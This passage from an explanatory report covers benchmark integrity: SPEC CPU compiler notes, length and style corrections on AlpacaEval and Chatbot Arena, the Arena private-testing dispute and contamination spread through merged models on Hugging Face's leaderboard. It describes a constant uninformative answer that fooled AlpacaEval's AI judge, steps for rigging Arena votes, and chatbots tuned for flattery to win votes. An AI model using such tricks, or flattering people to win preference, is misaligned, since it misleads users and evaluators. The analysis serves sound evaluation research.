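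Competitors are good reviewers because they lose sales to inflated scores, own similar equipment, and know the test programs very well. *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU®2026 on AMD EPYC™ 9755 Processor* (Kashyap, Ramanathan and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyzes how the new suite's programs use each part of a processor. It was published in September 2026, four months after the suite came out. All three researchers work at AMD, Intel's main rival in server chips. Such knowledge helps an engineer both recognize a suspicious result and design a chip or compiler that does well on the test. Kashyap and colleagues write that such studies guide decisions about compilers and caches.

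The Intel case exposes two gaps. First, many of the companies submitting results had no reason to complain, because they benefited from the same optimization. xFusion and Hewlett Packard Enterprise compete to sell servers, but both used Intel's compiler, so the optimization raised both their scores. Only makers of other processors lost out. SPEC then put the notes on the server makers' results, although the optimization was in Intel's product. Second, testers have to disclose which compiler they used and how they set it, but not how it works inside.

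It is also unclear whether a competitor caught the optimization, because SPEC didn't say in its note who found it or when. ServeTheHome pointed out that Intel had already removed the optimization from the compiler used for most results on its next generation of chips, and suspected that SPEC and Intel had dealt with it some time before the notes appeared.

The ruling came late. The xFusion score stood without a warning for more than nine months, and by the time SPEC acted, over 2,600 results had gone through its process. Most were for a generation of chips that Intel had already replaced, so many buyers would have used the scores before the warning appeared. Because SPEC left the results up with a note instead of deleting them, anyone can still inspect the settings and see what the ruling covered. But someone who copies only the scores into a comparison will miss the note, and SPEC published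 no corrected figure to use instead.

The old suite also continues to have influence after the new one is released. xFusion tested another of its servers with CPU 2017 in June, a month after CPU 2026 came out, and SPEC (2026) published the result.

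## AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena: correcting scores for length and style

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena are leaderboards that rank chatbots by preference. A judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Timing programs, as SPEC does, or checking guesses against labels, as ImageNet does, wouldn't work for a request like "help me write to my landlord", which has many good answers. The judges favored long, heavily formatted answers, so the maintainers corrected the scores statistically while keeping the same tasks and judges.

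### How preference leaderboards work

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare two models' answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 805 fixed instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answered each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then read the two answers in random order and gave the probability that it preferred the tested model's. The tested model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

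Chatbot Arena (started by the research group LMSYS, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena) uses human judges. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, votes cast after learning the names don't affect the ranking. Because visitors write the questions, there is no fixed test to leak, but it can take weeks for a new model to get enough votes. AlpacaEval was a cheap way to approximate the Arena ranking.

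### Why long answers win

Scale AI, a data company, runs a similar voting leaderboard. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare chatbots trained by AI agents, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

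AI judges also prefer longer answers. Dubois and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave under other instructions. It won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Preferring longer answers is partly reasonable, since they may cover more of what the user needs. But judges can easily see length and formatting without checking whether the answer is right. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because human judges showed a similar bias. They changed their minds after the leaderboard became popular and it became clear how much developers could gain from the bias.

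### Bradley-Terry scores and style terms

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a single strength βᵢ. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. To put them on a familiar scale, Arena multiplies them by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant. A model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them, and a 400-point lead gives it ten-to-one odds.

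Giving each model a single score is a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores implied. This discrepancy matters to a lab measuring how much a new version improves on the old one, but correcting it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

To correct for style, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* added four terms to the regression in August 2024:

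P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The features z₁ to z₄ describe how the two answers differ in length (counted in tokens), headers, bold passages and lists. Each one starts as

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

and LMSYS then puts all four on a common scale. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

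The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the length gap between the same two models varies from question to question. If A beats B more often on the questions where A writes more, the fit attributes the extra wins to γ₁. The corrected leaderboard ranks models by β alone, which amounts to predicting how people would vote if every pair of answers had the same style.

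LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on the proportional scale, had 28% higher odds of winning. This advantage is equivalent to about 43 rating points.

Suppose a hypothetical model called Verbose always writes 600 tokens, another called Terse always writes 200, and they format their answers alike. The length feature is (600 − 200)/800 = 0.5. If its standard deviation across all battles is 0.3, the gap is 1.67 standard deviations, and the regression attributes 0.249 × 1.67 = 0.415 to length, which is equivalent to 72 points. If Verbose wins 55% of the votes between them, it is 35 points ahead before the correction and 37 points behind after it. The regression predicts that Verbose would win only 45% of the votes if both wrote answers of equal length.

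In Huang and colleagues' study, human voters put NVIDIA's own chatbot first with 1,182 points, ahead of the best agent-trained model with 1,161. Adding style terms to the regression lowered these scores to 1,094 and 1,095, practically a tie. The model with the shortest answers gained 91 points but was so weak that it stayed last.

### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval began correcting its scores for length in April 2024, four months before Arena began correcting for length and style. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with one term for the model, one for the difference in length, and one for the difficulty of each instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

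Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena had not yet corrected its own scores, and its voters also liked long answers. The correction probably improved agreement because GPT-4 favored length even more than the voters did.

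Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. A model from Snorkel fell eight places. Its answers were on average more than twice as long as those from that version of GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues thought the pattern was consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

A developer could still raise the corrected score by asking a model for more detail, though usually by less than before:

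| Model | Win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction removed almost all of the score gap between concise and detailed answers for Mixtral and about three quarters of it for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, it only shrank from 13.8 points to 12.2, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly. Some difference in score is legitimate, because a model prompted to be brief may leave out something useful.

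The correction also created a new way to cheat. AlpacaEval estimated the effect of length separately for each model, so that a new entry would not change the scores of older ones. A developer could keep a model's best answers and cut all the others to a few characters. The model would then lose whenever its answers were short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. In a test, GPT-4's answers altered this way had a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length effects, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Arena is less exposed to this trick because it estimates one length effect from everybody's votes, which a single developer can't shift very far.

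A more damaging attack came in October 2024, when Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted a program that gave the same uninformative answer to all 805 instructions. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The program's uncorrected win rate was 76.9%. The length correction raised it by almost ten points because the answer was short.

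The attack exploited a flaw, unrelated to verbosity, in how the AI judge processed its input. Human judges would have rejected the answer. Keeping the questions private would not have prevented the attack either, because Zheng and colleagues prepared the answer without using AlpacaEval's instructions.

### What the correction did to Arena's ranking

LMSYS introduced its correction with two puzzles: why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. The new ranking moved both in the expected direction. LMSYS also reported what happened when it corrected for length or formatting alone:

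| Model | Uncorrected rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had been tied for sixth place, and the correction spread them over 14 places. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

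LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor because the coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less. But formatting may still have affected scores, because the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the regression splits a shared effect between the two, and each coefficient depends on which other variables are included.

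The correction needed no new questions or votes, and LMSYS released the data and code so that others could try different features. At first, though, it was optional. Huang and colleagues date its adoption as Arena's default to May 2025, so for about nine months visitors saw a ranking that rewarded length unless they chose the corrected one.

### Biases that the first version missed

A regression can only remove the effects of features that have been measured. By April 2025, chatbots on Arena had become noticeably more enthusiastic, and the four style terms did not cover tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and also counted emoji. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adding tone and emoji count to the regression lowered Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta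 had tuned for the site, and raised the more subdued Claude 3.7. Emoji count made almost no difference once the regression included tone.

Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer slower answers, and suggested that they took the wait as a sign of deeper thought. It added loading time to its regression. When it corrected for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering dropped from second place to seventh. Because reasoning takes time, this correction risks penalizing models for reasoning that improves their answers. In Scale AI's data, the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts.

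Style effects also differ between tasks. Arena has a separate leaderboard for models that search the web, whose answers often contain links and citations. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on August 26, 2025 the maintainers returned this leaderboard to uncorrected Bradley-Terry scores by default. They had noticed that style affected search votes differently and wanted to study the effects before correcting for them by default. This was sensible because a correction with the wrong coefficients can distort a ranking as much as the original bias.

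Changes to the site can also introduce new biases. In March 2026 Arena began converting 10% of its one-on-one chats into battles, in which two randomly chosen models take over a conversation already under way. In these battles, people favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier replies. On May 12, 2026 Arena began counting these votes and added a term for each bias to the regression.

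An early sign of the second one appeared in votes from April to July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that Google's Gemini models did better in follow-up rounds when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. This advantage may not be only a bias, since a model may be better at continuing a conversation in the style of a related model. But without the correction, developers whose models people already chat with most would benefit most often.

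### Bias or quality?

The main objection to style control is that nobody has shown how much of the style effect is bias. A worked explanation makes the answer to a math problem longer and may also make it better. LMSYS gave a similar example in 2024, acknowledged that its analysis was observational, and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

The error could be large. In the example of Verbose and Terse, the regression deducted 72 points from Verbose's lead. If half of the length effect came from more useful content, the right deduction would have been 36 points, leaving the two models level. The full correction would then have given Terse an undeserved 37-point lead.

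The best recent test comes from Compar:IA, a voting leaderboard run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. They compared the raw ranking with one corrected for formatting and another corrected for formatting, length and language, and then checked all three against benchmarks that don't rely on votes:

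| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting corrected | All corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many tests combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The formatting correction slightly lowered these rank correlations for all seven benchmarks that Zilinskas and colleagues could use. If the corrections had mainly removed bias, the correlations should have risen. The differences were small enough to be chance, so they are not good evidence that the correction does harm, but they do count against assuming that a corrected ranking must be a better guide to ability. The benchmarks are also an imperfect standard, because an assistant can be pleasant and useful to talk to without being good at research mathematics.

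The corrected French ranking agreed slightly better with Arena's, but the improvement was again small enough to be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues also showed AlpacaEval's success in 2024 by comparing it with Arena's votes. Agreement between two preference rankings doesn't show whether the preferences reward the right things.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that a single coefficient can average over very different effects. Considering only formatting, a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when the user had asked a single question, but only 7% in longer conversations. Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they have read more, though users who continue a conversation may differ in other ways. Varied vocabulary, which is not one of Arena's four style terms, also had a strong effect, with 17% higher odds of winning per standard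 deviation. A developer who wanted votes could train for that next, and it is hard to say whether a maintainer should correct for it or regard it as good writing.

A similar difficulty arises when a developer does respond to votes. In the second stage of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, each AI agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The agent whose chatbot had come last raised its median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the chatbot's deficit against NVIDIA's model shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the correction did not remove the full advantage of longer answers, or users had good reason to dislike the old ones, a fifth of which were shorter than 150 characters. Another agent's chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about as long as before.

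An experiment that varied an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed could separate bias from quality. Until someone runs one on a large scale, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and corrected rankings side by side. The choice of default can greatly change a model's displayed rank. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with style control, the default, and 47th without it.

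## Chatbot Arena: rules on private testing and votes

Chatbot Arena's maintainers could correct votes for style because they had all the votes, but they had less control over which models companies entered. A company could test many unreleased models under code names and publish only the score of the one it released. This practice became the subject of a public dispute in April 2025.

### Llama 4 Maverick

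In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone can download. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, took second place on Arena. In a statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reprinted on April 8, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

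Arena blamed Meta's interpretation of its policy and promised new rules. However, the policy that LMSYS (2024) had published a year earlier already restricted the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download or use, so the experimental Maverick should not have qualified. Arena had no check that the model people voted on was the model the company released.

Arena's policy, last updated on April 30, 2026, now requires a company that wants a score listed before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The company must also release the model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released version. These rules make a repeat of the Maverick case harder, but a company can still choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, when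 Arena tests a public model. It could use this to give Arena's voters a friendlier assistant than its customers get.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), published at the end of April, is an audit of Arena covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They had started looking into Arena after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

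To find private tests, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025, including models' responses about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, just before the Llama 4 release. They also found ten from Google and one from the startup Reka, but none from academic labs. Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images had another 16 from Meta.

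Some companies' models also appeared far more often than others'. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka. Battles are valuable to a company that runs its own model because it sees every question visitors send it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had 29.7% between them. Private variants also bring in data. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

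To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions taken from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little to improve performance on other tasks.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores depend on a connected network of comparisons, so removing many models can make the remaining scores less reliable.

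### Arena's reply

Arena answered most of these claims one by one:

| Singh and colleagues' claim | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing was an unstated policy | The policy had been public since March 2024 |
| Arena favored a few large companies | Any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and Arena had tested nine for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI |
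| Testing ten variants can raise a score by about 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fresh votes reduce it to zero |
| Two entries of the same model got different scores | Their confidence intervals overlapped |
| Open models received little of the data | Open models made up 40.9%, once open-weight models were included |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has 500 questions and an AI judge, and not Arena's voters |

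Arena was only partly right about the policy. LMSYS had explained in 2024 that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the scores privately, and get up to 20% of the votes. But it had not said explicitly that a company could test many variants of one model and publish only the best, which Arena conceded by promising to say so in future.

The disagreement over open models' share of the data was mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attributed 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models. The combined share, 38.6%, is close to Arena's own figure.

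Arena's objection to the training experiment is sound. ArenaHard scores correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of questions. The experiment still shows that training on Arena data raises the scores an AI judge gives a model's answers to Arena's questions, though it is unknown how human voters would have reacted to those answers.

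### Luck and taste

Arena's 11-point estimate can be checked with the method used for Baidu's 200 ImageNet submissions. If a model plays n battles against evenly matched opponents, its Arena score has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or about 6 points with 3,000 votes. A company that enters k identical variants and keeps the best gains, on average, the standard error times m(k), the factor for picking the best of k.

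| Identical variants (k) | m(k) | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, luck adds about 14 points, the same order of magnitude as Arena's figure of 11. It adds more with 1,000 votes each, the minimum at which Arena now considers a rating stable.

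Singh and colleagues simulated a 100-point gain from testing ten variants, which luck alone could not produce. A gain that large would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which would require a standard deviation of only 27. The two figures can't come from the same assumptions, since testing more variants can't lower the expected maximum score. Arena was right to object that the size of the effect depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen themselves.

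"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small experiment on the live site. The researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary statistical noise. But a company exploits that noise when it enters several copies and publishes the best score.

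This advantage shrinks gradually as new votes come in. If Arena adds them to the 3,000 votes that made the variant look good, the 14-point advantage falls to about 9 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 3 after 12,000.

Fresh votes don't remove the advantage that comes from real differences between variants. Suppose a company tests 50 variants, and their true Arena scores have a standard deviation of 10 points because some are chattier or more flattering than others. With 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring variant will appear to be about 27 points above the average variant. About 8 of these points are luck and will disappear with fresh votes. The other 19 will stay, because new voters will like the same things as the old ones.

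The arithmetic largely supports Arena in the argument about luck, but it doesn't resolve the concern that companies can choose a model to suit Arena's voters. Arena argues that any sizable gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good for everyone. This is true only to the extent that Arena's voters reward what other users need. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines the risks of private evaluation, warns that models may overfit to the formats and topics popular on Arena.

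In Singh and colleagues' second experiment, Cohere had two candidate versions of a larger model. Each was slightly better on different benchmarks, so those tests gave no clear reason to prefer either. On Arena they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. If the intervals published with these scores are 95% intervals, two equal models would differ this much by chance only about 3% of the time. A company that cared about its Arena rank would have had reason to release the higher-scoring version.

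Usage data offers some outside evidence about Arena's rankings. In a 2025 blog post, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, was 20th on Arena. It was first that month on OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, and which ranks models by how much text they process. Price can distort OpenRouter's ranking, and so can one large customer switching models. But its users were choosing models for their own work, and many chose one that Arena ranked 20th.

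### Which recommendations Arena adopted

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy as of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score and forbid withdrawals | Not adopted for unreleased models |
| Cap private variants, for example at three per company at a time | Not adopted; companies may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
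| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Not adopted as proposed; public models usually have equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | Adopted in June 2025 |

The first recommendation matters most for selective reporting. Arena forbids companies from stopping the test of a model that is already public, and it publishes the score whatever the result. But a company can still withdraw an unreleased variant or learn its score privately, and Arena then removes the variant from the site.

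LMArena defends these tests by arguing that companies try many variations behind closed doors anyway, whereas on its site the public can take part. That is a fair argument for allowing the tests, but not for hiding the results. Willison complained that Arena had not addressed cherry-picking in its first response. He wanted each top model to have a footnote stating how many variants the company had tested and how they had scored. This would let readers estimate the effect of luck without stopping anyone from testing.

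Arena chose to label scores instead. In its reply to the audit, it had promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to its changelog, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label on September 18, 2025. This label covers every model that a company has tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, and remains until Arena has collected "enough" fresh votes. It applies to more models than Arena had promised, but readers no longer know how many votes are needed to remove it. The label addresses only scores inflated by luck, because fresh votes don't remove the advantage of a variant chosen to suit the voters.

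In November 2025 Arena also changed how it displays ranks. Each model now has a unique rank, shown next to the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Cohere's two identical copies would have had different ranks but overlapping ranges, so a careful reader would have regarded them as tied, though a company can still quote only the single rank in a press release.

Arena addressed unequal exposure by reweighting votes in July 2025. Votes from common kinds of battles now count for less, so showing Google's models more often should not in itself raise or lower anyone's score. Reweighting also widens confidence intervals and produces more ties, and it doesn't change how many questions the frequently shown models have already received. Arena still gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. Its rules require only 20% of battles to be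 between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

### Filtering the votes

Arena also changed which votes it counts, and it has recorded these changes in the public changelog since July 2025.

That month Arena strengthened two filters. The first limits duplicate questions, because many visitors type the same simple ones and a model could gain a lot by answering a few of them well. For the most frequent 0.5% of questions, Arena keeps a limited number of votes and discards the rest. This removes about 10% of all votes, which widens the uncertainty of a score by about 5%. The second filter uses a language model to find conversations in which a visitor tries to make a chatbot reveal its identity, for instance by asking its name, since votes from these conversations are no longer blind. They make up less than 4% of the total.

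On September 17, 2025, Arena added a third filter, which removes the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, whom it suspects of voting arbitrarily. In October it began removing battles in which a model had faced itself, which occasionally happened by accident when two servers offered the same model. In January 2026 it rebuilt its data processing to apply the filters more consistently, and reported that rankings barely changed. This suggests that inconsistent filtering had not distorted the rankings much, at least on leaderboards with many votes, though it doesn't show that the filters catch deliberate manipulation.

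The changelog also documents mistakes in scoring. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, uses session records as well as votes. One measure was how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score, and gave no credit for getting things right the first time. Arena explained the flaw and changed the formula on September 30. Two weeks later, it corrected a similar flaw in a measure of how models recover from failed commands. Anyone comparing scores from before and after such a change can at least learn from the changelog that the rules were different.

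### Rigging the vote

Researchers have also studied how someone could rig a voting leaderboard. The attacker must first identify which of the two anonymous answers comes from the model they want to promote. They can ask the models directly or recognize the model's typical phrasing. They then vote for that model, and cast ordinary votes in other battles to avoid attention.

An attacker does not need many votes to raise a model's score. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 honest votes against equally rated opponents. About 90 rigged wins would raise its score by 10 points, and about 500 would raise it by 50, before any filtering or reweighting. Finding battles that include the model takes more work. Reka's model appeared in at most 3.3% of battles. At that rate, an attacker would have to go through about 2,700 battles to cast 90 useful votes. One person could do this over a few weeks, and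 a program with many accounts could do it much faster.

Arena's identity filter catches direct questions about a model's identity, but it would miss an attacker who recognizes the model's style. The filter for anomalous voters would work best against people who vote at random or always in the same way, and less well against someone who mixes a few rigged votes into many honest ones. A company could cheat even more easily because it runs its own model. It could send an unusual question to Arena and check its own records to see whether its model received it.

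LMArena's maintainers named Sybil attacks, in which one person operates many accounts, as a particular concern in their mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*. They planned to add statistical defenses and optional logins. Mandatory logins would make such attacks harder, but would also discourage casual visitors, whose varied questions are the main reason to have a public vote.

### Selling evaluations to the companies on the leaderboard

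In 2024 LMSYS described Arena as a research project funded only by gifts of money, cloud computing and model access, with "no strings attached". According to Constantin, it became a company in April 2025, the month of the Maverick episode and the audit. The company, LMArena, raised $100 million in May and promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space".

On September 16, 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Investors put in another $150 million in January 2026. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) attributed this investment partly to labs' demand for feedback on how to improve their models. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

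According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Arena charges customers by the number of battles, votes and questions their evaluations use. Customers can use the service to test unreleased models. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more, and a strict cap on private variants could reduce its revenue. This now gives Arena a financial reason to keep rejecting a cap, though revenue can't have been its original reason, because it was defending unlimited testing several months before it had anything to sell.

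In its October funding announcement, quoted in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Arena argued that fixed benchmarks fail once models can detect that they are being tested, and that the world needs a neutral third party to examine how models behave in real use. It launched an index of model alignment at the same time. Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest. Labs pay for its data because they believe it reflects real users' preferences, and they would have little reason to buy it if they thought competitors could pay for a better rank.

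Neither argument removes the conflict of interest, so it matters how much outsiders can check. SPEC also depends on the companies whose products it ranks, but a company's competitors can demand the files behind its published score. Arena publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can inspect the method, but they also need the votes to recompute the ranking. In its mid-2025 policy, LMArena committed to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 1 of that year. The April 2026 policy drops this commitment, and Arena now describes what it releases as "a fraction of the data".

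## Open LLM Leaderboard: replacing the tests, then closing

From 2023 to 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, ran a leaderboard for these models. Anyone could submit a model, and Hugging Face tested it for free. Software scored the answers, so developers couldn't raise their scores by pleasing voters, as they can on Arena. But the questions and answers were public, so developers could train on them.

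The leaderboard began when a research team at Hugging Face tried to compare its results with published ones and couldn't reproduce them. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, companies published scores without the code behind them and usually used whatever prompts suited their own model. Clémentine Fourrier, the lead maintainer, said in Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, a 2024 podcast interview, that changing only the layout of MMLU's multiple-choice questions had moved scores by up to 30 points out of 100. On the leaderboard, Hugging Face gave every model the same questions in the same order and layout.

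By June 2024 the Open LLM Leaderboard had evaluated about 7,400 models, and more than two million people had visited the site in ten months. Some startups thanked the maintainers because a high rank had helped them raise money. DeepLearning.AI's *Challenging Human-Level Models* reported that developers relied on the scores to choose models and to check whether their own were improving.

### How contamination spread through merged models

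The first version averaged six widely used tests, including MMLU, the math test GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Within about a year, models had reached the human baseline on MMLU and two of the other tests. Fourrier pointed out that beating people on MMLU can be a bad sign. Some answers in its key are wrong, so a model may have to learn those mistakes to get a top score.

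Around the end of 2023, HDiffusion's *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* reported that two popular training datasets contained TruthfulQA prompts. The developers of many of the highest-scoring small models had used one of these datasets or built on a model trained on one.

Merging made this worse. A developer merges models by blending their weights, which takes a short script and very little computing. A user in *Expand the existing or introduce a new "knowledge base" of the leaderboard* described people who picked the top-scoring models, merged them and got a higher score. If the top scorers were contaminated, the merged model was too. In one chain that HDiffusion traced, a developer trained LeoScorpius on one of the two datasets, a second merged it into trinity-v1, a third built go-bruins on trinity-v1, and a fourth used go-bruins in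 another model.

People who merged a model affected by the leak could pass it on without knowing. In *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, rishiraj described how people had merged a suspect model called Marcoroni-7B-v3 into many others. Users traced several of Labonne's models back to it. Labonne, who had written popular course materials on building language models, replied that all of them should be flagged and started again from cleaner models.

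The maintainers first tried flagging suspect models. One of them ran an unfinished detection tool on the models that HDiffusion had listed, found contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and hid flagged models by default. Testing every model would have required detailed outputs that the leaderboard hadn't saved, so the maintainers asked users to report suspect models and checked each report by hand, which took time away from other improvements.

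Flagging could not keep up with merging. Marcoroni-7B-v3 disappeared from Hugging Face before anyone flagged it, and the maintainers didn't usually flag deleted models, so its descendants stayed on the leaderboard. *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* stated that every model with seven billion parameters (7B) that outscored one of Labonne's merges, itself a descendant of Marcoroni, appeared to be contaminated. Some accusations were false. HDiffusion's list at first included SOLAR, a model whose developers had used a cleaned copy of the data.

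Hugging Face also began hiding merged models by default. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 objected that this grouped honest merges with flagged and deleted models. New submissions needed a description and a license, but the maintainers had no good way to make developers disclose their training data or the models they had merged. Replying to TNTOutburst's *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, a maintainer said the team was overstretched and had paused its discussions about contamination.

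Contaminated models could still be good. Two users found go-bruins the best small model they had tried for tasks such as dialogue. Another user, who preferred trinity-v1, guessed that go-bruins' average score should have been about 66 instead of 75, still very good for its size.

### GSM1k: a fresh copy of one test

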